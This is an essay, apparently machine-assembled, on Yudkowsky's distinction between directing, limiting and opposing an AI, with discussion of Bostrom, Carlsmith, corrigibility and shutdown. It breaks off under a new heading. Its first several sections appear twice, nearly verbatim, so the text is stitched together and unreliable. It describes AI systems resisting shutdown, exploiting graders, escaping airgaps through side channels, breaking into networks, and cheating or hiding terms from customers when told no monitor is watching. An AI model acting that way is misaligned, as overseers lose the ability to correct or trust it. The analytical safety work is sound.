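# Directing, limiting and opposing an AI: Yudkowsky's distinction between three kinds of safety measure

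## What directing, limiting and opposing mean

Directing, limiting and opposing are three ways of keeping an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, distinguished them in a short article on Arbital, a website for explanatory writing. Directing an AI means making it want the right thing. Limiting it means designing it not to think or act in areas where its makers have not yet made it want the right thing. Opposing it means assuming that it would do wrong if it had the power, and trying to stop it from succeeding. Yudkowsky holds that a design should rely on directing and limiting, with opposing measures added as insurance.

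Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, when Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. One of Arbital's founders recalls in *Arbital postmortem* that Yudkowsky proposed the site around the summer of 2014. The founders hoped it would succeed Wikipedia, but it did not, and the project ended in 2017. By then Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words for it, mostly on AI. The team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum, has since moved Arbital's public pages there, as it announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025).

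Companion pages place the article in 2016 or the first weeks of 2017. Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last updated on 1 April 2016, still refers to "adversarial" precautions, in quotation marks, where he would later write of opposition. His *Niceness is the first line of defense*, last edited on 18 January 2017, refers readers to the three-way distinction by name. He probably settled on the terms between those dates.

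Yudkowsky had in mind a sufficiently advanced AI, meaning one capable enough that it would matter if it wanted to cause harm or get around its safety measures. Such an AI forms plans about the real world and may come to understand its own hardware and the people who run it. A chess program is far less capable than this. An AI can "want" an outcome in the sense that its computations pick actions to bring it about, whether or not it has feelings.

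The attitude behind the article is much older than the article. In a section of his design study *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) called "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude", Yudkowsky criticized the habit of treating an AI like a person suspected of plotting betrayal. People with this habit keep adding safeguards against events that could occur only long after the AI had begun to go wrong. He argued that by then it would be too late: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He proposed to aim for "unity of will", meaning an AI that arrives on its own at the wishes an idealized version of its makers would have. He still saw a place for safeguards. He thought a friendly AI and a careful programmer who look at the same risks should agree on precautions, if only because stray radiation might flip a bit in memory and produce a mind that the present AI would itself regard as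 unfriendly. The section therefore includes directing and safeguards that the AI endorses, but no counterpart to limiting.

### What becomes of a dangerous search

Yudkowsky's definitions are easiest to apply if we view an agent as a bundle of searches, each of which looks through possible courses of action in some domain for one that achieves a goal. A domain is any area of thought or action, such as use of the Internet. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives the example of an AI with the task of putting one strawberry on a plate. The AI goes through the strategies it can imagine until it finds one that would achieve this. Searches also start other searches. If an AI looking in general for ways to fetch coffee were clever enough, it would also look for ways to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

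The three measures differ in how they treat a domain where an AI's search could end in harm. In directing, the search runs, and the AI's makers do not mind if it succeeds, because the AI's goals there are good enough and it understands well enough which outcomes are good and bad. In limiting, the makers have not finished aligning the AI's goals with their own in that domain, so they design it not to compute there, and the search does not run. In opposing, the search runs and its success would be a disaster, so the makers try to ensure that it finds nothing.

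Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* illustrates the three approaches with the example of Internet access. A successfully directed AI with full access will do beneficial things with it, because it wants to do good and understands well enough which actions turn out well. A limited AI that is suddenly given an Internet feed will do nothing with it, because its programmers have not whitelisted the new domain, meaning they have not added it to the list of things the AI may think about. Operators who oppose an AI airgap it, leaving its computers without any network connection. They then worry that the AI might send mobile-phone signals by varying the rhythm of its memory accesses, so they put the processors inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Both precautions presuppose that the AI would use the Internet badly if it gained access.

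The limited AI in this example depends on a whitelist, which excludes the Internet feed even if the programmers never thought of it, because nothing new is on the list until they add it. A blacklist would exclude the feed only if they had thought of it beforehand. Yudkowsky makes the same point about plans, saying that if many new options suddenly open up, an AI limited to approved kinds of plan should take none of the strange ones until its users approve more.

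Limiting an AI seems to require a little directing. Arbital's article at one point describes an AI that is limited "by not wanting to act in newly opened domains" until a programmer does something, and that limit depends on what the AI wants. I think Yudkowsky could fairly say that the distinction survives, because limiting an AI requires much less directing than fully directing it does.

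## What directing, limiting and opposing mean

Directing, limiting and opposing are three ways of keeping an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, distinguished them in an article on Arbital, a website for explanatory writing. Directing an AI means making it want the right things. Limiting it means designing it not to think or act in areas where its makers have not yet made it want the right things. Opposing it means assuming that it would do wrong if it could, and trying to stop it from succeeding. Yudkowsky holds that a design should rely on directing and limiting, with opposing measures added as insurance.

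Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, when Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. One of Arbital's founders recalls in *Arbital postmortem* that Yudkowsky proposed the site around the summer of 2014. The founders hoped it would become the successor to Wikipedia, but it did not, and the project ended in 2017. By then Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words for it, mostly on AI. The team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum, has since moved Arbital's public pages there, as it announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025).

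Judging by its companion pages, the article dates from 2016 or the first weeks of 2017. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, which he last updated on 1 April 2016, Yudkowsky still writes of "adversarial" precautions, in quotation marks, where he would later write of opposition. By the last edit to *Niceness is the first line of defense*, on 18 January 2017, he was referring readers to the three-way distinction by name. He probably settled on the terms between those dates.

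Yudkowsky's distinction concerns sufficiently advanced AI, meaning AI capable enough that it would matter if it wanted to cause harm or get around its safety measures. Such an AI forms plans about the real world and may come to understand its own hardware and the people who run it. A chess program falls well short of this. "Wanting" an outcome can simply mean that the AI's computations pick actions to bring it about, whether or not the AI has feelings.

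Yudkowsky held the attitude behind the article long before he wrote it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long design study, the section "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude" criticizes the habit of treating an AI like a person suspected of plotting betrayal. People with this habit add many safeguards against events that could occur only long after the AI had begun to go wrong. He argued that this is too late: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He proposed to aim for "unity of will", meaning an AI that arrives on its own at the wishes an idealized version of its makers would have. He still wanted safeguards, and thought that a friendly AI and a careful programmer who look at the same risks should agree on precautions, if only because stray radiation might flip a bit in memory and produce a mind that the present AI would itself regard as unfriendly. The section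 therefore includes directing and safeguards that the AI endorses, but no counterpart to limiting.

### What becomes of a dangerous search

The definitions are easiest to apply if an agent is viewed as a bundle of searches, each of which goes through possible courses of action in some domain to find one that achieves a goal. A domain is any area of thought or action, such as use of the Internet. In Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, for example, an AI with the task of putting one strawberry on a plate goes through the strategies it can imagine until it finds one that would put a strawberry there. Searches also start other searches. If an AI looking for any way to fetch coffee were clever enough, it would also look for ways to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

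Suppose a search in some domain could end in harm. With directing, the makers let the search run because the AI's goals there are good enough, and its grasp of good and bad outcomes sound enough, that they do not mind if it succeeds. With limiting, the search does not run. The makers have not finished aligning the AI in that domain, or bringing its goals into line with theirs, so they design it not to compute there. With opposing, the search runs even though its success would be a disaster, and the makers try to ensure that it finds nothing.

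Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* illustrates the three approaches with the example of Internet access. A successfully directed AI with full access would do beneficial things with it, because it wants to do good and understands well enough which actions turn out well. A limited AI that suddenly received an Internet feed would do nothing with it, because its programmers have not added the new domain to the whitelist of things it may think about. In the opposing case, the operators airgap the AI, leaving its computers without any network connection. They then worry that the AI might produce mobile-phone signals by varying the pattern of its memory accesses, so they put the processors inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The operators take both precautions on the assumption that the AI would use the Internet badly if it gained access.

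The limited AI in this example depends on a whitelist, which excludes anything new by default. The Internet feed is therefore excluded even if the programmers never thought of it. With a blacklist, they would have to think of the feed beforehand and forbid it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about plans. If many new options suddenly open up, an AI confined to approved kinds of plan should take none of the strange ones until its users approve more.

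Limiting does seem to need a little directing. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky describes the limited AI as "not wanting to act in newly opened domains" until a programmer does something, and that is a fact about what the AI wants. The distinction still holds because limiting requires much less directing. To direct an AI on the Internet, its makers must get it to tell good from bad across an enormous range of online actions, whereas to limit it they only need it to recognize that the Internet is not on the list of permitted domains and to stay off it for that reason.

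The labels also apply to a measure in a particular domain, not to an AI as a whole. Engineers could direct an AI in protein design, limit it in human psychology, and also keep it in a Faraday cage.

Yudkowsky prefers directing and limiting to opposing, but he does not rank directing above limiting or claim that directing alone is enough. There are two acceptable ways, he writes, to avoid running a search for ways to hurt people: make the AI good enough to search in the domain, or have it not search there. Opposing matters only if both have failed. *Non-adversarial principle* summarises this as "Prefer 1 & 2", where 1 is directing and 2 is limiting. *Niceness is the first line of defense* describes the first line as an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, but the article on the three measures restates that principle to cover both directing and limiting. Designers should imagine that every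 oppositional measure is absent or has failed, and think only about direction and limitation. Limiting is for unfinished work, and a domain stays closed until the makers have aligned the AI in it. Yudkowsky also thinks some opposing measures are worth having, such as a big red lever that cuts all electricity to the computing centre, as long as nobody relies on them.

Yudkowsky also tentatively mentions a fourth kind of measure, stabilizing, which may not reduce to the others. His examples are numerically stable arithmetic and code that does not leak memory. A sufficiently advanced AI would repair such faults in itself, but a less advanced one might not. He thinks this could cause trouble if the makers intend to run the AI at the less advanced level, or if an early error causes a change that is "reflectively stable", meaning that the AI keeps it when it later examines itself. For example,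 a rounding error might shift the weight an AI gives to one of its goals. Once more advanced, the AI would judge the shift by the goals it now has and see nothing to correct. Stabilizing is hard to fit under the other three kinds because a memory leak is not a search, so there is nothing in it to direct or oppose.

### Bostrom's division

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already divided safety measures into capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. *Motivation selection method*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four methods of motivation selection. Direct specification means writing down the AI's goals or rules. Domesticity gives the AI modest goals of narrow scope. Indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out what to value, and augmentation starts from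 a mind with decent motives and makes it more intelligent. Bostrom's capability control methods are boxing (physical or informational confinement), incentives, stunting (limiting the AI's intelligence or knowledge) and tripwires (tests that shut the system down at signs of trouble).

Bostrom's motivation selection and capability control do not match directing and opposing neatly, because some methods of each kind work by limiting. Domesticity works on the AI's motives, but it mostly limits the AI, because an AI that aims only to answer the question in front of it has little reason to search anywhere else. What Bostrom calls stunting can be either limiting or opposing. Suppose that developers keep a dangerous subject out of an AI's training data. If the AI has no project that calls for the knowledge, the gap helps to keep a search from starting, and the developers have limited the AI. If the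 AI is already looking for a way to do damage and only ignorance holds it back, they are opposing it.

Bostrom classifies safety measures by whether they act on the AI's powers or its aims, while Yudkowsky classifies them by whether any computation is working against the people who run the AI. One can usually apply Bostrom's division by inspecting the measure, but applying Yudkowsky's requires knowing something about what is going on inside the AI, which makes some cases hard to classify.

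### Three hard cases

A monitor, a program that watches the AI's activity and alerts the operators to anything odd, can both oppose the AI and have its cooperation. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky proposes that designers ask of every safety measure how to keep it from setting the AI and its programmers against each other. Ideally, the AI should want the measure to be there. If it wants the monitor, it is not looking for a way to blind it. Yet the operators may well have installed the monitor on the supposition that the AI could turn bad, and Yudkowsky defines opposition by that supposition. If a fault altered the AI's goals, the monitor could become an obstacle to the AI without anyone having changed the monitor.

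It is probably sensible to classify the safety plan rather than the hardware. A plan that works only because the AI wants the monitor relies on directing. A plan that needs the monitor to catch an AI trying to evade it relies on opposing. This keeps the definitions usable, but an operator who sees an AI leave its monitor alone still can't tell whether the AI wants the monitor or has merely found no way around it. In a variation from Yudkowsky, the AI does the monitoring itself, replacing programmers who watch for unexpected gains in power and are ready to pause it. The AI detects any new capability that nobody has vetted and pauses until somebody has. This variation is a form of limiting because the AI stops at the edge of what its programmers have approved.

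A threatened penalty is harder to classify, because it can produce perfect behaviour. Suppose the operators threaten to delete the AI's projects if they catch it on the Internet, and the AI stays off. Its goals in that domain are unchanged, even though it looks directed. The threat has changed only the consequences of acting on them. Let G be what the AI would gain from an undetected visit, L what it would lose if caught, and p the chance of being caught. The attempt is worth (1 − p)G − pL to the AI, so it holds back as long as p is greater than G/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, the threat works until the AI finds a plan with less than a one-in-ten chance of detection, so the threat gives the AI a reason to search for such plans. By the definitions this is opposing, and Bostrom too classes incentives as capability control, although a threat leaves the AI's powers unchanged.

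In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), the alignment researchers Turner and Baker consider an AI with two parts: an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them. Suppose the makers want diamonds. The grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield, and training gives the actor a single motive, to find the plans that the grader scores highest. The actor therefore strives for a high score, not for diamonds, although the design looks like directing because the makers have specified something they want and built an AI to strive for it. A plan that fools the grader into returning an enormous number scores higher than one that would make a respectable quantity of diamonds, so the actor looks for ways to fool the grader.

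They explain the point through a mother and her son. In one version, she brings up a child who values working hard and behaving well. In the other, the child values his mother's verdict that he works hard and behaves well. While the children are young, the results are the same, and both mothers relax. As the child who cares about the verdict comes to understand his mother better, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and that spending time near the teacher somehow counts in his favour, so he does that more and works a little less. Once he is made vastly more intelligent, he discovers that writing a certain string of scribbles on the blackboard, with his head cocked at 63 degrees, would make her return a score of ten million, where she used to give an eight or a nine. The other child has no interest in the scribbles, because he cares about working hard and writing them would not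 count as that.

The story rests on a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. Anyone who picks the highest-rated of many options is partly selecting for errors in the ratings. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the grader will overrate the top-rated of ten plans by about 1.5 points, the top-rated of a thousand by about 3.2, and the top-rated of a million by about 4.9. Errors like these grow slowly and would be tolerable. Turner and Baker accept this for ordinary life, where a person choosing between three research projects may misjudge one because they are grumpy, without much harm. They worry about graders that make rare but huge errors, and about an actor capable enough to find those errors directly.

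They object only to a particular motive. The objection does not apply to using a grader to train an AI, provided that the AI ends up caring about diamonds. Choosing a more modest goal does not help, since a powerful actor would also exploit a grader of dog-petting or noughts and crosses. They also doubt that making the grader cleverer in step with the actor would work. Checking a plan may be easier than inventing one, but they argue that this advantage disappears when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs plans to defeat it. They suspect that even a human-level grader would not withstand a human-level actor.

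In Yudkowsky's terms, the grader here serves the same purpose as the Faraday cage. The system is running a search whose success would be unwelcome, and safety depends on that search finding nothing. Writing a good goal into the specification is therefore not enough for directing. One also has to check whether each search in the system would be welcome if it succeeded, including searches that one part of the AI runs against another.

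The contrast between the two children holds even though the well-brought-up child also makes errors when he evaluates his plans, and some plan presumably exists that would exploit them. He has reason to avoid such a plan, because it would be a mistake by his own standards, whereas the other child is looking for one. But this defence of the contrast assumes that his values are the right ones. If his mother had instilled a slightly wrong idea of hard work, he would pursue it wholeheartedly, with no grader to fool and no internal conflict, and she might be appalled at the result. Removing the grader ends the search for ways to fool it, but does not ensure that the makers would welcome the results of the searches that remain.

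## Why opposing should be only a fallback

Yudkowsky's case against relying on opposition rests on what he calls the non-adversarial principle, a design rule that an AI and the people who run it should never come into conflict. In his off-switch example on Arbital, designers should first ask how to make an AI that wants the switch to exist, and only afterwards think about opposing it, for instance by posting armed guards so that it can't destroy the switch.

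### Running a search you hope will fail

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's makers are responsible for everything that happens inside the computer, because all of it follows from something they did. An AI may rewrite its own code, but the new code is still a consequence of the old. If some computation in the machine is searching for a way to hurt people, its makers caused it to run, and at the very least they are spending computing power on a search that they hope will fail. He compares this to building a toaster with one element that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools it down again.

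On Yudkowsky's view, an AI's search for a way to escape is a design fault even if it never finds one. Operators who see an AI try to escape and fail should be astonished that it tried and look for the assumption that was false, rather than congratulate themselves on the box.

The developers of current AI systems do not write the systems' motives. They choose a neural network, training data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's numbers until it scores well. When Yudkowsky asks "Why not write different code instead?", he assumes that developers know which code would give a different result. They could end up running a harmful search that they did not choose in any ordinary sense and cannot remove by deleting a line of code.

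Some critics go further and reject the comparison with computer security, on which much of the argument draws. They argue that a burglar plans how to get past a lock, while training is a mathematical procedure that involves no reasoning about the developers. They add that models trained on a great deal of text have become better at inferring the intended rule from a few examples, whereas earlier models tended to learn a shortcut. Yudkowsky's defenders can accept that training is neutral, because a neutral search for a program that scores well may still find one that works against its developers. Both camps grant that a misaligned AI could work against its makers, but they disagree about how often training would produce one.

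The claim about responsibility still holds despite this objection, since developers choose the data and the measure of success, and can decline to run the result. But the principle is much harder to follow when developers cannot work out a model's motives from its code. They cannot be sure they have followed it, and the less sure they are, the more they need a fallback.

### Blocking what nobody has thought of

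If a harmful search is already running, makers who want to block it have to block strategies they haven't thought of. The strategies to worry about are the ones nobody has thought of, and Yudkowsky concedes that his own examples of a surprising escape, such as radio signals from memory accesses or an AI that talks an operator into releasing it, are no longer surprising because a person thought of them.

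One could object that a list is unnecessary because a good barrier blocks whole classes of attack at once, and sometimes one can prove that it does. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* responds with a dialogue between a cryptographer and the builder of a machine that performs a dangerous action only when given a 20-character password. The program outputs "Yep" for the right password and "Nope" for any other, and the builder has proved mathematically that it can output nothing else. The machine stands in a fortress, in a room with twelve locks and its own electricity supply, and a single Ethernet cable connects it to the world.

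The cryptographer expects to extract the password easily. The program compares a guess with the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. By timing the replies, an attacker can work out the password one letter at a time. If the password were 20 lower-case letters, someone guessing blindly would face 26²⁰ possibilities, or about 2 × 10²⁸. With the timing leak, 26 × 20 = 520 guesses are enough. Network delays would blur the timings, but even repeating each guess a million times would take only about half a billion guesses.

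The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the replies and not their timing, because the builder had not thought of time as something that could carry information. A barrier against a whole class of attacks therefore depends on how well its designer has identified the classes. Timing attacks are also possible in practice, since a more complicated one worked against secure web servers in 2003.

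Recent AI systems have begun to find ways past a barrier that its builders did not plan. Two OpenAI models broke into a hardened test network in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), although the institute, a British government body, had planted no way in. The conditions helped the models, because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards. The news site Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Breaking in was also the assigned task, since the institute builds these networks to measure whether a model can carry out an attack on its own. The result is therefore evidence of what models can find when told to look for a way in, but it doesn't show whether they would look unasked.

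Screens for training data have a similar weakness. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. Here too the model was following instructions, and it could practise against the screen. The screen is one of several defences Anthropic uses.

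Both tests also fit awkwardly with Yudkowsky's principle that we should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt us, and in both the researchers ran one on purpose. He could answer that they were directing the models, by his definitions, because they wanted the search to succeed and show them where the holes were. That seems right as long as the researchers keep control of what the search finds, since data that can quietly corrupt a model helps them improve the screen but could also help someone else get past it.

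### Knowing that the barrier holds

Even if the makers did block every route, they would have trouble finding out that they had. *AI safety mindset* explains this with a loose analogy from logic. A bridge designer needs a design that stands up, while a security engineer needs one that withstands every attack within the opponent's reach. The second requirement is harder to meet, and it is also harder to know when it has been met, because a thousand failed attacks are only evidence that the next one will fail.

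Security engineers manage fairly well with imperfect defenses against human opponents. They can make it so difficult for a foreign government to read someone's files over the Internet that it has to send a burglar instead. According to Arbital, security is unobtainable against an opponent as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. The nearest thing might be a machine that can only output 20 bits at fixed times in answer to questions about mathematical proof. Twenty bits allow just over a million different messages, far fewer than a text conversation does, but even that machine might leak information in some other way. Arbital's advice to a security professional who had to build an unhackable operating system with the world's fate at stake is to ask that the world's fate not depend on it.

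This argument is stronger the more capable the AI is than the people guarding it. Opposing measures can therefore be adequate for a while and later become inadequate, possibly without anyone noticing.

Yudkowsky wants designers to plan first without barriers and, as Arbital recommends, to imagine that the AI will get Internet access on some random Tuesday. His note on niceness as the first line of defence gives a psychological reason for this, which is that thinking about boxes and airgaps distracts designers from imagining an AI that will not want to hurt anyone, however much power it has. Afterwards, they should assume that this first line has failed and add whatever barriers might help against an AI of realistic power.

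Yudkowsky wants opposing measures to be treated the way engineers treat the containment shell of a nuclear reactor. They build a thick, expensive concrete shell in case the core melts down, but they plan never to need it and wouldn't allow a meltdown just because the shell would contain it. He would likewise airgap an AI under development, however strong its design seemed.

### The omnipotence test

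Yudkowsky proposes a thought experiment to check whether a design depends on its barriers for safety. Suppose the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. If the result would be a disaster, only the AI's ignorance or weakness had been preventing one, and its makers should treat that as a bug.

The test is meant to uncover general faults through an extreme case. If NASA's engineers found that a space probe's software would crash whenever seven planets lined up, they would fix it even if no such alignment was due during the mission, because the crash would mean that the program handles some general case wrongly. *AI safety mindset* acknowledges that this standard would be a poor use of money for a word processor. It suits projects where failure is catastrophic and developers cannot wait for customers to report faults.

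The comparison is weaker for trained models, because NASA's engineers can find and change the faulty instruction. The test is less demanding than its name suggests, because an AI that pauses whenever it gains an unvetted capability would pass. A limited AI could therefore pass even if it couldn't be trusted to rule the world.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, questioned the test in a comment on the page. He pointed out that many AI systems will consist of interacting parts and that the world may contain many AI systems. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted safety even if one part became omniscient while the others did not. Christiano thought this would be nice to have but ambitious, and he was not convinced that it mattered much, because he did not expect huge gaps in power to open up unnoticed during normal operation. He also responded to the suspicion that a system which fails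 at a large gap might fail at a small one, arguing that one can say fairly precisely how small a gap has to be.

Yudkowsky replied that a system is badly designed if it becomes unsafe when part A grows much smarter than part B. He said the system should detect when this is happening and then limit A or shut down, and he asked what would make it safe otherwise. A third commenter pointed out that Christiano had said the scenario was unlikely, not that it was safe.

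Yudkowsky's and Christiano's positions are closer than they sound. Yudkowsky's detector needs a threshold, and somebody has to know roughly how large a gap is tolerable to set it, which is the estimate Christiano thinks people can make. Yudkowsky also refuses to bet that the gap will never cross that threshold. His detector is worth having if it takes few resources, but it has to go off before A becomes clever enough to fool it, so it brings back a small version of the problem it was supposed to solve.

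In a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a broader objection. Much like Bostrom, he separates motivation control from option control, which shapes what an AI can do and what happens if it tries. He thinks writers on AI safety dwell too much on two extremes: an AI that is safe with any amount of power, and barriers that hold whatever the AI wants. He cites Yudkowsky's test as an "especially extreme" instance of the first. We trust other people on neither basis. Hardly anyone would deserve trust with unlimited power, and the crime rate depends both on parents teaching their children that stealing is wrong and on shopkeepers locking their doors.

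Carlsmith compares an AI's best way of going rogue, meaning seizing power that nobody meant it to have, with its best alternative. One can put the comparison into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *S* the value of success to the AI, *F* the value of failure, *C* its reluctance to take the necessary steps and *N* the value of behaving well. It behaves well if

N > pS + (1 − p)F − C.

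Suppose *S* is 100, *F* is −50 and *N* is 10. If the AI has no reluctance (*C* = 0), it behaves as long as its chance of success, *p*, is below 40 per cent. If *C* is 15, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Better security lowers *p*, better training raises *C*, and treating the AI well raises *N*, so several imperfect measures together can keep the AI behaving even when none of them would be enough alone.

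The omnipotence test sets *p* to 1 and removes the steps that the AI might be reluctant to take. The possibility of failure then no longer affects its choice, and it behaves only if *N* exceeds *S*. The AI in the example would go rogue under this test, although with ordinary powers it might have behaved well for years. Whether that makes it a bad design depends on how close to 1 its chance of success could really get.

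Carlsmith concedes that it is "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent could easily take over the world if AI improves extremely fast. His hope of avoiding this rests on other powerful AIs, which could improve security and watch the strongest one. If they teamed up with it instead, he says, the situation would look dire. *AI safety mindset* is sceptical of such schemes because people who propose to set AIs against each other tend not to think through how the AIs might cooperate. Carlsmith's account seems to me the better description of systems that people can still catch and correct. It is less reassuring about systems that would succeed at almost anything they tried, and for those systems the test no longer looks so extreme.

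### Watching what a model does when it feels safe

Developers can't test an AI's motives by making it omnipotent, so they have to judge them from its behaviour. This means the argument about knowledge also counts against Yudkowsky's preferred measures. Just as developers can't rely on opposing unless they know that no attack will succeed, they can't rely on directing unless they know that no situation will bring out a bad motive, and they can't list every attack or every situation. His best answer is that a well-directed AI isn't looking for a case where the safety measure fails, whereas an AI behind a barrier is. But an AI with bad motives may behave well for as long as it thinks someone is watching.

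Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, tried to get past this by changing what a model believes. Telling a model that nobody is watching does not work well, because it may suspect a trap. They therefore trained models further on invented documents that made the claim credible, then checked whether the models' behaviour got worse. In one test, the model Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant for a fitness company whose memberships renewed at nearly double the price, with a cancellation deadline that passed before customers received their reminder. The researchers had instructed it to care only about sales, and to hide this whenever someone might be reading. When a notice said that conversations were not being saved, the model kept quiet about these terms in 11 per cent of trials before training on the documents and 90 per cent after. Without the notice, the figure rose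 only from 3 to 14 per cent.

The effect of suspected oversight is even clearer in a coding test with another model, DeepSeek V3.1. When told that the monitor was down, the model cheated in 16 per cent of attempts before the extra training and 58 per cent after it. It never cheated in attempts where its reasoning showed doubt about the outage. An evaluator can learn very little from good behaviour in those attempts about what the model would do if it believed no one was monitoring it.

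This is a rough version of the omnipotence test. The researchers give the model no new powers, and they plant a false belief, whereas Yudkowsky imagines an AI with perfect knowledge. An omniscient AI would know that the documents were false, and Haroen and colleagues expect that very advanced models might discount them too. None of the 13 openly available models they first examined reliably hid bad motives on its own, so they prompted two models to do it and used a third that another group had trained to seek reward. The third is the more realistic case because its motive came from training, and its rate of misconduct under the notice rose from 9 to 33 per cent. The same procedure had no such effect on the ordinary version of that model, which suggests that it mostly reveals a motive rather than creating one. Continued good behaviour does not show that a model has passed, because the documents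 may have failed to convince it.

### Defence in depth

If developers can't be sure of a model's motives, they might stop ranking the measures and use as many as they can. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, leans toward this view in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He thinks making AI safe will take defence in depth, as in computer security, with many imperfect layers that make up for one another's weaknesses, rather than a single brilliant insight.

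Adding layers of protection works well against accidents. If three independent layers each miss one fault in ten, only one fault in a thousand gets through all three. Layers work less well against an AI that is looking for a way through. If it can try a thousand separate approaches, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, it has about a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works. An extra layer can even make a system less secure. The designers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a component that sent each letter back through the wheels a second time. As a result, no letter could ever be encrypted as itself, which codebreakers found extremely useful.

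Barak has a good answer to the thousand attempts, which is that detection matters more than prevention. He quotes a former colleague's remark that houses escape burglary because of their alarms, not their locks. An intruder can keep trying a lock until it opens, but has to avoid an alarm on every attempt. An alarm that detects one attempt in ten will almost certainly go off within fifty attempts. Barak is thinking largely of people who misuse AI, for instance to make weapons, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI that misbehaves. The argument fails if the AI can practise unmonitored, as Claude could against the safety screen, or if the first undetected success is enough to do irreparable harm.

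Yudkowsky's principle already allows for much of this, since it keeps opposing measures as insurance. Barak wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and other precautions. A developer could follow both pieces of advice by designing the model as though nobody will monitor it, then monitoring it very well. The two approaches conflict when the model's alignment is unfinished, the monitoring looks good, and the developer has to decide whether to switch the model on. Someone who relies on layers of safety measures might switch it on if there were enough layers. Yudkowsky would have the developer finish the alignment first, or keep the model out of the areas where its alignment is incomplete.

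## Directing: can an AI be made to accept a shutdown button?

Yudkowsky's standard test case for directing is a button that makes an AI save its state to disk and stop. The behaviour is easy to describe, but Arbital lists many things the AI must want, or not want, for the button not to cause conflict. The AI must want the button to exist, and want to suspend itself when the button is pressed. It must want the button's state to reflect what its operators decide, without wanting to influence that decision in either direction. It must also not want the press to lead to anything other than an orderly suspension. Building an AI that never thinks about the button would also avoid the conflict, but that would be limiting the AI rather than directing it.

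Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, turned this into a mathematical problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, and they study the button as the simplest case of correction. They also require that any new agents the AI builds obey the button, and that the AI otherwise does its job.

### Why an AI would resist

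It is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. It is harder with an AI that can work out that being switched off would keep it from achieving its goal. Yudkowsky's slogan for this reasoning is "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and it applies to almost any task. An AI that makes paperclips and an AI that makes people smile would both achieve less while switched off, so both have a reason to stay on. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means. Arbital's *Utility indifference* points out that an AI needs only a goal and some foresight to reason this way, not a survival instinct.

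In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the argument proves less than its users think, because staying on may help with one of an AI's goals without serving all of them together. An AI that also cares what people want from it might stop on request. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting it has picked up but drops it when he tells it to.

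Thorstad uses the dog to answer a theorem by another philosopher, Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, Thornley proved that an agent which expects a better outcome with the button unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button in itself. Thorstad replies that an agent with any respect for human wishes would care about tampering, at least after someone had asked it to stop. The theorem indeed does not cover such an agent, but directing has to make an AI respect such requests, and Thorstad's reply leaves open how hard that is.

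Whether an AI can be made to accept a shutdown button depends partly on how well training carries over to new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed that if an AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, one can construct unfamiliar situations where most of those goals favour staying on. Thorstad finds the assumption of equal odds implausible. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one, although nobody trained it on albino snakes, and it could likewise learn to honour shutdown requests in situations its training didn't cover.

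### Why simple fixes fail

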